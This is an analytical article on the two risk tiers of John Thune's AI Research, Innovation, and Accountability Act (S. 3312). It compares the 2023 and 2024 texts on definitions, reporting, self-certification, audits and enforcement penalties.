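# Risk tiers in John Thune's AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act

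## What the bill is and how it sorts AI systems into two tiers

The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) was a United States Senate bill that never became law. It would have placed duties on organisations using AI for certain important decisions, and it sorted those AI systems into two tiers. The lower tier was "high-impact" systems, which decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Organisations using them would have had to file reports with the Department of Commerce. The upper tier was "critical-impact" systems, which are used in biometric identification, critical infrastructure or criminal justice. Organisations using these would have had to assess the systems' risks and certify that the systems met federal standards.

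John Thune, a Republican senator from South Dakota, was circulating a draft of the bill by July 2023. At the time, some large AI companies and legislators favoured licensing, which would require companies to get the government's permission to operate. Axios (2023) obtained the draft and reported that Thune's office preferred self-certification, in which a company tests its own system and declares that it complies. The office expected this approach to lead to fewer bottlenecks in Washington and more innovation. Thune introduced the bill on 15 November 2023 with two Republicans, Roger Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito, and three Democrats, Amy Klobuchar, John Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján. Wicker called it a "light-touch framework" in the announcement, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2023). Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat,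 and Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, joined later.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 31 July 2024 by voice vote, which records no individual positions (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). In a statement the same day, Thune asked for a floor vote "as soon as possible" (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, formally reported the bill on 18 December 2024, but it lapsed without a floor vote when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Thune, by then majority leader, had not reintroduced it as of late September 2026 (Kight, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, 2026).

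The bill exists in two versions because the committee replaced the entire original text. The "2023 text" is the bill as introduced, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023). The "2024 text" is the committee's substitute, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act* (2024). The two versions differ considerably in their definitions, which determine who has obligations under the bill.

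### Deployers, developers and end users

Most duties in both texts fall on the deployer, an organisation that uses or operates an AI system for itself or for others. The 2024 text also counts as a deployer anyone who substantially modifies a system or trains it on new data. A developer is an organisation that designs, codes, produces or owns the underlying system but does not deploy it.

Both texts exempt an organisation that is solely an end user, but only the 2024 text defines the term. Under that definition, an end user runs a system without substantially modifying it, and got the system from a deployer that files the bill's paperwork for it. An employer's status can therefore depend on whether its vendor complies. An employer that rents a hiring tool is an end user, with no duties, if the vendor files. If the vendor does not file, the employer no longer fits the definition and may itself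 be the deployer.

The 2023 text excluded deployers from the definition of developer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) that companies that both build and deploy a system would escape the developer's obligations. The 2024 text addresses this with a new section that subjects an organisation in both roles to both sets of requirements. However, the drafters left the old exclusion in the definition, so under a literal reading no organisation can hold both roles for the same system. A court would presumably let the new section prevail, since it would otherwise have no effect.

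### Five questions

A deployer would classify a system by working through five questions. A system must pass all five to enter a tier, and neither text prevents it from entering both.

| Question | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | An engineered system that produces outputs for human-defined objectives, with varying adaptability and autonomy | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs |
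| Is it solely for defence or intelligence use? | If so, it is outside both tiers | Same |
| Does it bear on a listed decision? (high-impact) | A person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance | Same list, plus government services |
| Does it bear on a listed decision? (critical-impact) | Collection of biometric data without consent; critical or space-based infrastructure; criminal justice | Collection or analysis of biometric data without consent; critical infrastructure in listed sectors; criminal-justice actions by governments and their contractors |
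| What part does it play in the decision? (high-impact) | "Specifically developed" to make it | "Specifically deployed" to make it or substantially replace human discretion |
| What part does it play in the decision? (critical-impact) | Used, or intended for use, to make it | Used, or intended for use, to make it or to "substantially replace or facilitate" human discretion |
| Does it meet the risk condition? (high-impact) | Significant risk to constitutional rights or to safety | Significant risk to safety, or violation of rights under the Constitution or federal law |
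| Does it meet the risk condition? (critical-impact) | Significant risk to constitutional rights or to safety | Significant risk to safety, or violation of rights under the Constitution |

The first two questions exclude few systems. Almost any machine-learning product counts as an AI system under either definition, though the 2024 requirement that a system "infers" how to produce its output may exclude a simple formula with fixed weights. The defence exemption covers only systems that would be used solely by the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency, so a product sold to both the army and a city police force is not exempt.

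The committee narrowed the upper tier's coverage of infrastructure. The 2023 text used the broad definition in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which covers any asset so vital that its loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. The 2024 text keeps that definition and adds two requirements. The Secretary of Homeland Security must have determined that the infrastructure is critical, and it must belong to transportation, energy, electricity, communications, manufacturing, or the supply and production of water and hazardous materials. This excludes banks and hospitals. It also excludes space-based infrastructure, unless it fits one of the listed sectors, as a communications satellite might. The AI must also bear on "an operational component" of the infrastructure, which would seem to exclude a utility's billing software.

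In the lower tier, the 2024 change from "specifically developed" to "specifically deployed" matters more than the added category of government services. The 2023 wording depends on the purpose of whoever built the system, while the 2024 wording depends on the purpose of whoever put it to use. If a landlord sets up a general chatbot to accept or reject tenants, only the 2024 definition covers it, because the landlord deployed the chatbot for that job but nobody developed it for that.

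The two tiers also came to differ in how much a person may remain involved. The 2023 text required AI in both tiers to "make decisions". Under the 2024 text, a high-impact system must make the decision or substantially replace the person who would have made it, while a critical-impact system need only "facilitate" that person's judgement. A program that recommends an action to a control-room engineer therefore qualifies as critical-impact, but one that recommends a candidate to a hiring manager does not qualify as high-impact. It is unclear how much a system must contribute to "facilitate" a judgement, because the word "substantially" may or may not apply to that verb.

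### The risk condition

To qualify, a system must bear on a listed decision and do so in a way that endangers safety or affects legal rights. This risk condition excludes more systems than any other condition.

The 2023 text defined "significant risk" as "a combination" of severity, high intensity, high probability and long duration in a possible harm to individuals. Suppose an AI system helps run a regional power grid and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a blackout that kills dozens of people. The harm is severe and intense, and it may last, but it is not probable. If "a combination" means all four properties, the system does not pose a significant risk and falls outside the upper tier. The Future of Life Institute raised this objection in May 2024, using the failure of an infrastructure control system as its example, and asked the sponsors to let any one of the properties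 suffice.

The committee did roughly that in the 2024 text, which defines a significant risk as a risk of harm that is high-impact, severe, high-intensity or long-duration, or else a high probability of "substantial harm". The grid system now meets this definition because of severity alone. A system that often causes moderate injuries but never kills anyone can meet it because of probability. The new wording may be too broad, since it sets no minimum probability for severe harm, and a lawyer could argue that a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal accident is enough.

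The committee widened the safety half of the condition but seems to have narrowed the half that concerns rights. Under the 2023 text, a system met that half if it posed a significant risk to rights, whereas under the 2024 text it must be used in a manner that "violates rights". Read literally, this excludes a system that poses even a serious risk of infringing someone's rights but has not yet done so. Few lawyers would advise a deployer to place its system in a tier on this ground, because the deployer would be conceding that the system was unlawful and would then have to send the government a report about it.

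The Constitution, with rare exceptions such as the ban on slavery, restrains only governments and people acting on their behalf, so a shop or an electricity company ordinarily cannot violate a customer's constitutional rights. The lower tier still covers private companies because it includes the words "or Federal law", and federal statutes forbid private employers, landlords and lenders to discriminate. The upper tier lacks those words, so a private deployer will usually fall into it only if its system poses a risk to safety.

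This is a reading of the text, and the committee might have disputed it. The committee left no explanation. Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, lists the bill as reported "without written report". A court that wanted the tiers to work could treat "violates" as loose drafting for "threatens". But the 2024 text elsewhere calls for developers to recommend safeguards against "risks to safety or to rights", so the drafters used milder wording there and not in the definitions.

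The Future of Life Institute, responding to the 2023 text, wanted to delete the risk condition. It objected that the bill's assessments exist to find out how dangerous a system is, yet a deployer owes one only if it already regards the system as dangerous. A deployer that sees no danger, or says it sees none, can therefore avoid the assessment. The institute proposed presuming that every system in a critical function poses a significant risk. This would close the gap, but it would also cover a good deal of harmless software used in places such as power stations and courthouses. The 2024 text kept the condition, and the wording on rights makes the institute's objection stronger than it was when first made.

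### Five systems under the bill

A résumé screener that rejects half of a company's applicants before anyone reads them makes a decision about employment, so it could fall in the lower tier. Bad hiring software rarely endangers anyone's safety, so the 2024 text would usually cover the screener only if it violates federal law, such as the ban on racial discrimination in hiring. The 2023 text mentioned only constitutional rights, which a private employer cannot ordinarily infringe, so a strict reading would have excluded most of the companies the lower tier was plainly written for. If the software only ranks the applications and a recruiter reads every one, the 2024 text excludes it even if the ranking is biased, because the lower tier does not cover systems that only facilitate a decision.

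Face recognition that a shop uses to spot suspected thieves at the door doesn't fit either tier well. The lower tier doesn't cover it. The draft that Axios saw in July 2023 listed access to "physical places of public accommodation", but that item was gone by November. The upper tier mentions biometric identification without consent, and the 2024 text adds "analysis" to "collection", which brings in matching faces as well as filming them. But the decision must concern the collection or analysis of the data, and the decision that hurts a customer is the one to throw them out. Neither text specifies whether a notice on the door amounts to consent. Even if the system meets these conditions, the shop is a private business, so the system falls in the upper tier only if it also poses a risk to safety. A guard who confronts the wrong person might create that risk. Reasonable lawyers would disagree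 about how to classify this system.

The power-grid controller is the clearest example of an upper-tier system under the 2024 text. That text lists electrical infrastructure, covers systems that only advise a human operator, and counts severe harm however unlikely it is. Under the 2023 text, the same controller could have been excluded if severe harm was unlikely. The duties don't apply if a city owns the utility, for a reason that matters more in criminal justice.

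Suppose a county runs its own software to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and judges consult the score when they set bail. The 2023 text would not have put this software in the upper tier, because it required the system to make the decision itself. The 2024 text requires only that the system facilitate the decision, and a wrong score could well amount to a significant risk to safety, since it could lead to needless months in jail or the release of someone violent. So the software is a critical-impact system under the 2024 text. But both texts give the upper tier's duties to a "critical-impact AI organization", which they define as a non-government deployer, so the county would owe no risk assessment or certification, while a private contractor operating the same software for the county would owe both.

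The lower tier's wording includes no such exemption. Its reporting duty falls on "each deployer", and the 2024 text added government services to the list of decisions, so a county that used AI to decide welfare claims would seem to have to report. But the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) found that the bill contained "no intergovernmental mandates", meaning no enforceable duties on state, local or tribal governments. The office did not explain its reasoning. Its finding is consistent with the treatment of the county's risk score but hard to reconcile with the wording of the lower tier.

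A general-purpose frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day and can draft a contract, write software or tutor a child. Neither text assigns such a model to a tier based on its size or abilities. It falls into a tier only when someone deploys it for a listed use. The deployer then carries most of the duties, while a developer that only supplies the model must give the deployer information about it. A separate rule, outside both tiers, would have required online platforms to tell users about AI-generated content.

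### The dispute over general-purpose models

The Future of Life Institute considered this a serious omission. It argued that any general-purpose system above a certain level of capability inherently risks behaving dangerously in ways nobody trained it to, and it proposed putting every system more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in the critical-impact tier. It acknowledged the bill's focus on regulating uses, but said this approach does not suit a model with countless uses. People may use such a model for policing or infrastructure even if its maker neither intended nor foresaw this, so the Institute argued that somebody should examine it beforehand.

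The same versatility is also the basis of the case for regulating uses. Axios noted that generative AI can supply a cake recipe or a deepfake of a world leader, and the difference in stakes has little to do with the model's size. A small, old program used to decide who gets bail can do more harm than a very large one used to plan dinners. Rules tied to use also spare developers whose products aren't used for sensitive decisions, which is part of what supporters liked. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, praised the draft as "smart, targeted AI legislation", and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, commended the bill for a narrow approach that avoided overregulation. The institute also approved of matching requirements to impact. A fixed measure of capability, such as the institute's own threshold, also becomes outdated quickly, since models far less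 powerful than today's best passed GPT-4 long ago.

The bill handles the institute's own examples better than the criticism suggests. Under the 2024 text, a utility that connects a general model to its control room becomes the deployer of a critical-impact system, whatever the model's maker intended, and must assess the risks before switching the system on. The objection is much stronger for harms that involve no listed decision. Someone who uses a frontier model to write malicious code or get help with a biological weapon is not deciding anyone's access to housing or managing a power station. The company that offers the model to the public has not deployed it for such a purpose either, so neither tier covers that company. Thune has since moved some way towards the institute's concern. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that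 in September 2026 he said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me". The successor bill he was discussing with Klobuchar would cover the developers of those models directly.

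## The reports, assessments and certifications each tier requires

A system's tier determines what its deployer must send to the Secretary of Commerce, and when.

### Transparency reports for high-impact systems

Both texts require the deployer of a high-impact system to send the Secretary a "transparency report" before deployment and every year afterwards. The deployer must also send an updated report after a material change to the system's purpose or to the type of data it processes or trains on. For example, a company must send an update if it starts using its résumé screener to decide promotions, but not if it doubles the number of résumés in the training data, because the type of data is the same.

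Neither text requires anyone to publish the transparency report or show it to the people the system turns down. Neither text delays the duty to report, so it would have begun on enactment. It is unclear what a deployer should do about a system already in use on that day, since the deployer can no longer report "before deploying" it.

The 2023 text of the bill, printed in the Congressional Record, mainly requires information about the system: its purpose, intended uses, benefits and input data, the tests the deployer ran before each deployment, and the monitoring planned for afterwards. The deployer must also name any AI systems or datasets it relies on from other companies and, if available, supply performance metrics and known limitations. The 2024 text, as the U.S. Senate printed it, drops most of this list and requires information about how the organisation manages risk.

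The new questions come from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, published in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities. "Map" means working out what a system is for and what could go wrong, "measure" means choosing metrics and testing against them, and "manage" means deciding which risks to deal with first and then dealing with them. The four parts of the 2024 report follow these functions in order.

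The framework sets no pass mark and lets each organisation decide how much risk it will accept. The 2024 text keeps this approach by requiring a method "based on the risk tolerance of the organization". A lender could file a complete and truthful report describing a high tolerance for error and very little testing. The 2023 text didn't set a pass mark either, but it would have made the lender list its tests, giving an official specific tests to question.

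The committee also changed what counts as trustworthy AI. NIST's list of desirable characteristics includes "fair with harmful bias managed", and the 2023 text included that phrase in the upper tier's assessment. The 2024 text uses a version of the list in both tiers but replaces the phrase with protection of constitutional rights and compliance with federal law. A résumé screener that marks down graduates of small colleges may be unfair without breaking any federal law, and the 2024 list wouldn't prompt its deployer to discuss the problem.

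In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate floor speech, Thune (2023) presented the lower tier as a modest burden, "subject solely to transparency reporting requirements". The law firm DLA Piper's *US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework* (2023) suggested that these reports might affect companies more than any upper-tier requirement, because high-impact systems far outnumber critical-impact ones.

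A rule that the committee added in 2024 would have reduced that effect. Under it, the Secretary "shall deem" a deployer or developer compliant with the whole section if it manages risk in accordance with any applicable rules or supervisory guidance from a relevant federal agency. The 2023 text only required the Secretary to remove duplicate requirements, within 90 days of enactment and yearly after that. Bank regulators have long issued guidance on how lenders should manage the risks of their statistical models, so a bank that followed such guidance could perhaps have used AI to refuse loans without filing anything. This would have spared the bank from answering to two regulators. But the other agency's rules need not mention AI or require a report, so the Secretary might never have learned that the system existed. Employers and landlords would probably have filed most of the reports, because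 federal agencies seldom supervise how they manage risk.

### What developers must tell deployers

A deployer that rents its AI from another company cannot describe the training data or design without help. Both texts oblige a developer that has agreed to supply a deployer to provide the information the deployer reasonably needs for its filings. In both tiers, this includes:

- the size and sources of the training data, and any copyrighted or personal data in it
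- the model's size, architecture, and types of input and output
- its capabilities, limitations and risks
- its intended purpose, and the uses and users that the developer permits, restricts or prohibits

The 2023 text covered only "known" risks. The 2024 text adds "reasonably foreseeable" ones, so a developer can't avoid disclosing an obvious problem by not looking for it. The developer must also recommend safeguards in case customers use the system in unintended ways.

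It is unclear whether a developer that posts a model online under a standard licence has "agreed" to supply every company that downloads it. If not, the developer has no duty to those companies under this provision, but they must still file their own reports.

Both texts excuse deployers from disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information. The 2024 text narrows the trade secret protection from anything "relating to" a trade secret, as in the 2023 text, to information "constituting" one. The change matters less than it seems because a company could still describe much of its internal testing as confidential business information, and the reporting section provides no procedure for challenging that description.

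These exemptions mention deployers but not developers. Read literally, the bill requires a developer to disclose its model's size and architecture to each customer that deploys the model in either tier, although several leading AI companies keep those details secret. Such companies would presumably insist on non-disclosure agreements, and the deployer could then withhold the details from the Secretary as confidential.

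### Risk assessments for critical-impact systems

The upper tier's main document is the risk management assessment. It covers the same four NIST functions as the 2024 transparency report, in almost the same words, because the committee reused the upper tier's list for the lower tier. But a critical-impact deployer must also address each function "through a documented TEVV process", meaning testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Engineers generally use "verification" for checking that a system meets its specifications and "validation" for checking that it meets its users' needs. The bill's definition of TEVV also includes data-quality standards, error tracking, detection of unexpected behaviour, and ways to remedy harm the system causes.

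The deployer must finish the assessment at least 30 days before release and update it at least every two years. An update may find that nothing significant has changed, but where practicable it must also summarise any significant deviation from expected performance. The 2023 text counted the 30 days back from the date the deployer made the system "publicly available". A utility never makes the software that runs its grid publicly available, so the deadline might never have applied to that software, which the tier was clearly meant to cover. The 2024 text fixes this by adding the date of deployment.

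The deployer has 90 days after completing the assessment to send the Secretary a report outlining it. For a release on 1 June, the assessment must be complete by 2 May. If the deployer finishes that day, the report is due by 31 July, 60 days after the release. A landlord, however, must report its high-impact tenant-screening software before using it. Finishing an assessment earlier also makes the report due earlier, so a deployer that would rather not report before release has a reason to finish late. The delay does limited harm because the bill bars the Secretary from using the report to stop a release.

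The Secretary may ask the deployer for more information, but once the Secretary or another federal agency issues a standard on one part of the assessment, the deployer no longer has to answer requests about that part. A standard from a private body can have the same effect if the Secretary considers it appropriate. When adopting a standard, the Secretary must also specify what deployers may leave out of future reports. The drafters evidently wanted certification to replace disclosure, which would spare companies from doing the same work twice. But the Secretary would then have less information about a system when its deployer starts certifying it.

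### From enactment to the first binding standard

The Secretary would have to write the standards, which neither text contains. The first step would be to set up an advisory committee of up to 15 members within 180 days of enactment. The members would come from AI companies, universities and consumer groups, and the 2024 text adds trade unions in the technology sector. Within a year, the Secretary must produce a three-year plan for certification and send it to the committee and to Congress. (The summaries from the Office of Sen. John Thune mention a five-year plan, as the July 2023 draft did, but both texts specify three years.) The Secretary may not issue a standard before submitting the plan. Each standard then needs the committee's review and a period of public comment.

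A standard normally takes effect between 180 days and one year after the Secretary issues it, though the Secretary may choose another date for good cause.

| Date | Step | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | The bill becomes law and high-impact reporting begins | Assumed enactment date |
| 30 June 2025 | The advisory committee is in place | Deadline in both texts |
| 1 January 2026 | The Secretary submits the certification plan | Deadline in both texts |
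| Early 2027 | The Secretary publishes a draft standard for comment | Assumption |
| 1 July 2027 | The Secretary issues the standard | Assumption |
| Late December 2027 to 1 July 2028 | The standard becomes binding | Normal limits in both texts |

On these assumptions, no company would certify anything for about three years. Even if the Secretary took the full year to write the plan and issued a finished standard the same day, the standard would normally take effect about 18 months after enactment. Both texts also require a mechanism for taking public comment on each standard and updating it at least every two years, which is slow for such a fast-changing technology.

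The assumed dates could slip indefinitely, because neither text sets a deadline for issuing a standard. The bill orders the Secretary to issue standards, but also requires the plan to include a process for considering whether "certain" standards are appropriate, necessary or duplicative of international ones. The most likely reading is that the Secretary must issue some standards but may choose which. A Secretary who disliked the project could argue that this process allows rejecting all of them as inappropriate. Federal courts can order an agency to act when it delays unreasonably, but these cases are much harder to win when the agency hasn't missed a deadline.

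Some critics worried instead that the bill was too hasty. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported the bill because it builds on NIST's framework, but he relayed a Center for Data Innovation analyst's objection that the bill was "jumping the gun". The analyst feared that standards written before anyone understood the needs of different sectors would fit them badly. The lack of a deadline partly addresses this concern, since the Secretary can wait for better evidence. The requirement to consider whether each standard suits the particular type of system also partly addresses it. Thierer would have narrowed the two tiers or relied more on voluntary practices.

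The 2023 text required a federal standard to "align with and be interoperable with" existing private standards. The 2024 text requires only that it "not unintentionally contradict" them, so the Secretary could depart from an industry standard on purpose.

### Self-certification and vehicle-safety law

Once a standard takes effect, the deployer certifies to the Secretary that its system complies. Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 text requires an official or outside tester to approve the system. The 2023 text headed this provision "Self-certification of Compliance". The committee deleted "Self-" from the heading but did not change the main sentence, and the summary that Sen. John Thune's office released after the vote still described deployers as self-certifying. More importantly, the 2024 text now requires the plan to include "a mechanism for determining compliance". The committee let the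 Secretary choose the mechanism, which could be a checklist or independent testing.

A deployer may not certify if, in exercising reasonable care, it has "constructive knowledge" that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. The law attributes constructive knowledge to someone when a reasonably careful person would have known. Suppose a standard requires a grid controller to return control to a human within one second of a sensor failure, and the utility's own logs record a delay of ten seconds. The utility could not certify the system, even if its executives had never opened the logs. If careful testing would have missed the fault, however, the utility could certify in good faith even though the certificate was false.

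Neither text specifies when the certificate is due, or whether a deployer must renew it after changing the system, for example by retraining its model every month.

Much of this wording closely follows car safety law, which dates from 1966. The U.S. Code's *Standards* (2018) requires each vehicle-safety standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to "be stated in objective terms". Like the bill, it sets an interval of 180 days to one year before a standard takes effect, with an exception for good cause. The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) forbids a carmaker to certify a vehicle if, in exercising reasonable care, it has "reason to know" that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. The bill changes "reason to know" to "constructive knowledge" and keeps most of the rest.

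The bill's temporary exemptions follow the same model. The Secretary may exempt a system from a standard if the exemption serves the public interest and helps the deployer develop or evaluate a feature at least as safe and secure as the standard requires. The U.S. Code's *General exemptions* allows carmakers similar exemptions, as well as others, such as for small manufacturers in financial hardship. But it limits an exemption for a new safety feature to two years and to 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months. The bill sets no maximum length and no limit on how widely the deployer may use the exempt system, although the Secretary must publish the reasons for each decision.

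The parallel is weakest on who certifies. A carmaker certifies a product that it designed, whereas the bill puts this duty on the deployer, which may be a utility running a model that another company built. The developer must supply information but doesn't have to certify anything. Under vehicle law, when one company builds a chassis and another finishes the vehicle, the finisher must certify either that it followed the first company's specifications or that it takes responsibility for compliance itself. The bill has no equivalent, so a utility would have to certify the whole system based on its developer's documents and its own tests.

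Carmakers also know that the government may check their work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office, says that the agency buys new vehicles from dealers each year and has independent laboratories test them, but does not approve vehicles itself. A failure can lead to an investigation and a recall. The programme began in 1968, and the agency regards it as a strong incentive for quality control.

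Neither text of the bill creates such a programme. The 2024 text's compliance mechanism could become one, but running it would be harder than testing cars. The Secretary cannot buy a working grid controller from a dealer, so testers would need access to the utility's own equipment and staff. They would also need a clear measure of success. A laboratory can measure a car's stopping distance, but experts have no agreed test of whether software is safe enough to advise a judge on bail.

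### The case for outside audit

Besides avoiding licensing bottlenecks, the sponsors had broader reasons for regulating lightly. In the Senate speech, Thune argued that light regulation had helped the American internet industry grow and that falling behind China in AI would endanger national security. He also argued that the bill would not rush the country into rules before legislators knew what needed regulating. These are good reasons not to make companies wait for a licence, but weaker reasons to avoid audits, which can take place after release and need not delay anything.

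In a February 2024 speech, three months after introducing the bill with Thune, Senator John Hickenlooper argued for audits, saying that in the long term "we cannot rely on self-reporting alone" (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards, Calls for Protecting Consumer Data, Increasing Transparency*, 2024). He wanted qualified outsiders to check companies' claims of compliance, much as the government audits tax returns instead of taking people's word for them. The speech was mainly about generative AI, but the argument applies at least as well to software that runs a power grid. Hickenlooper also warned that without common standards for audits, companies might hire the cheapest auditor.

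Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, another sponsor of Thune's bill, also proposed the VET AI Act. It would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators and to study the market for their services. *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*, from Capito's office, justifies the measure by saying that AI companies make claims about their safety testing "without any independent verification". The Commerce Committee approved the VET AI Act on the same day as Thune's bill, according to *Hickenlooper AI Bill & Six Other Hick Bills Pass Senate Committee* (2024), from Hickenlooper's office. The two bills could have worked together, since NIST's guidelines might have helped a profession of AI auditors to develop, and the Secretary could later have written independent testing into a TEVV standard.

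Audits would cost money, and neither tier exempts small companies. The 2023 text exempted smaller firms only from the requirement that online platforms give notice about AI-generated content, and the committee removed that exemption in 2024.

R Street Institute's *The Hickenlooper AI Auditing Bill* raises a deeper objection to compulsory audits, that "there are no binary metrics" for the correct amount of safety, privacy or security in a system. It praises the VET AI Act for keeping audits voluntary. But if nobody can define a pass, a company's own certificate is no more meaningful than an auditor's. Vague standards arguably strengthen the case for an outside auditor, because a deployer has a strong incentive to interpret them in its own favour. An auditor that the deployer chooses and pays has some of the same incentive, which is why Hickenlooper wanted auditors to meet standards of their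 own.

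## How the rules would be enforced, and the limits on enforcement

The Secretary of Commerce would enforce the rules for both tiers, and an organisation that broke them would usually get a chance to fix the problem before facing a penalty.

### From a violation to a penalty

Suppose an employer uses a high-impact résumé screener and never files a transparency report. Under both texts, when the Secretary learns of this, he or she must immediately notify the employer and order it to submit the report. The employer has 15 days from the notice to do so. If it files in time, it faces no penalty, even if it has screened applicants without a report for years. If it misses the deadline, the Secretary may take enforcement action.

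The upper tier has a different procedure. If a utility's grid controller fails a federal standard, the Secretary must notify the utility and order it to fix the problem. The utility must acknowledge the notice in writing and, within 10 days, report what went wrong, what it has done about it and how it has dealt with the people affected. A utility that discovers the failure itself must tell the Secretary "without undue delay" and then follow the same steps. Neither text sets a deadline for the repair. The Secretary may penalise the utility only if its remedy is insufficient.

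The Future of Life Institute wanted to abolish this "right to cure". It argued in its comments on the 2023 text that complying costs money, so a company would do better to wait for a notice that might never come. This is a serious problem in the lower tier, where the Secretary has no list of the organisations using AI and so cannot easily spot a missing report.

The institute also argued that the companies affected are mostly large and can keep up with new laws. That is true of the leading AI developers, but the bill's duties fall mainly on deployers, which include small landlords and employers. Some of them could honestly misjudge whether their software belongs in a tier, and a warning seems fair in those cases. Congress could have limited the right to cure to a first violation, though a company could still have put off complying until its first notice without risking a penalty.

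The right to cure would not protect a company that knowingly filed a false certificate. A separate federal law makes it a crime to lie to a government agency about something material.

### The size of the penalties

In the 2023 text, the penalty for each violation is the greater of a sum of up to $300,000 and twice the value of "the transaction" behind the violation. The 2024 text replaces the transaction's value with the value of the AI product deployed.

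| Value of the transaction or product | Twice the value | Largest penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $5 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Under a literal reading, the doubled value is also a minimum, because the penalty must be the greater amount. The Secretary could then fine the owner of a $5 million product either $10 million or nothing. The drafters probably intended a maximum, since both texts let the Secretary set penalty levels based on the seriousness of the violation, the violator's culpability and its record of cooperation.

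The 2023 wording closely follows the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department also enforces. An illegal export usually has a price, but a missing report may not involve a transaction, so the institute expected the $300,000 limit to apply often. It calculated that this amount was 0.00014% of Microsoft's annual revenue.

The committee partly fixed this by switching to the value of the product. Suppose a utility buys a grid controller for $5 million and later pays $100,000 for an update that makes it fail a standard. Under the 2023 text, the utility could argue that the relevant transaction was the update, which would limit the penalty to $300,000. Under the 2024 text, the product is the controller and the penalty could be $10 million. But the 2024 text has no method for valuing software that a company built for itself or downloaded for free. The institute also asked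 whether skipping an entire assessment counts as one violation or as one for each missing item, and the 2024 text does not settle that.

The institute proposed basing the maximum on a percentage of the organisation's annual revenue, as the EU AI Act does. This would deter large companies much more. It would also expose a supermarket chain to an enormous maximum fine over one missing hiring report, even though its revenue has almost nothing to do with AI. The chain would have to rely on the Secretary to impose a smaller fine.

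### When the government could stop a system

Both texts bar the Secretary from keeping a critical-impact system off the market because of the findings in the deployer's assessment report. If a report showed that a system failed one emergency test in ten, the Secretary could ask for more information but could not block the release on that basis. The institute objected that companies must generally remove a consumer product from the market if there is reason to believe it is unsafe. It wanted the Secretary to be able to block any system whose reported risks were unacceptable.

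Such a power would have brought the bill closer to the licensing that its sponsors wanted to avoid, since a company's report would have to satisfy an official. It might also have made the reports less candid, because a company that could lose its product by describing a weakness has a reason to describe it vaguely or not look for it. Both are reasons for caution, but they are weaker when a failure could black out a city.

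The Secretary also could not enforce the certification duty before issuing a standard, which might take about three years. Enforcement would thus have started later for the tier with the more dangerous systems. In the meantime, employers could face penalties over hiring reports, but utilities could not face any over certification.

It is less clear whether a utility could also skip its risk assessment during those years. Under both texts, nothing in the subsection on standards authorises enforcement against a critical-impact organisation before a relevant standard exists, and the utility might claim that this protects it. But the duty to assess and the power to impose penalties come from other sections, so the Secretary would probably win.

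The Secretary's strongest power is to ban an organisation from deploying AI systems, but only if the organisation intentionally violates the law, a regulation or an order. The institute thought intent would be "remarkably difficult to prove" without internal documents that the Secretary was unlikely to have. This is right about a first violation, but less convincing after the Secretary has ordered a company to fix a system, because a company that ignores the order would struggle to claim that the violation was accidental. The ban would be of little use against a company that tries to fix a dangerous system and fails.

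The ban applied only to critical-impact systems in the 2023 text, but the 2024 text extends it to high-impact ones. Neither text limits how long a ban may last or confines it to the system involved in the violation. A bank that deliberately withheld one report could perhaps lose the right to use AI for any lending decision.

A court could stop a system without proof of intent. If the Secretary refers a case, the Attorney General may ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The bill allows injunctions only for violations of section 207, which covers standards and certification. The Attorney General could seek one over a grid controller that fails a standard, but not against an employer that refuses to file a transparency report or a utility that refuses to perform a risk assessment. For those failures, the Attorney General could sue only for a penalty.

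Under federal vehicle-safety law, the model for much of the certification section, the Secretary of Transportation can order a carmaker to notify owners of a safety defect and fix it for free, even if the carmaker broke no standard and did not act intentionally. Neither text of the bill includes a similar power. If a grid controller met every federal standard but proved dangerous in an unforeseen way, the Secretary of Commerce could revise the standard but could not order the utility to fix the controller in the meantime.

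### Investigations and complaints

The 2023 text, as printed in the Congressional Record, sets out what the Secretary is to do "upon learning" of a violation but provides no way to learn of one. The 2024 text lets the Secretary investigate, including in response to outside complaints. A rejected job applicant could then complain about an employer, but would first have to suspect that software had made the decision. Neither text requires the employer to disclose this. Employees would know more, but neither text protects them from retaliation for reporting their employer.

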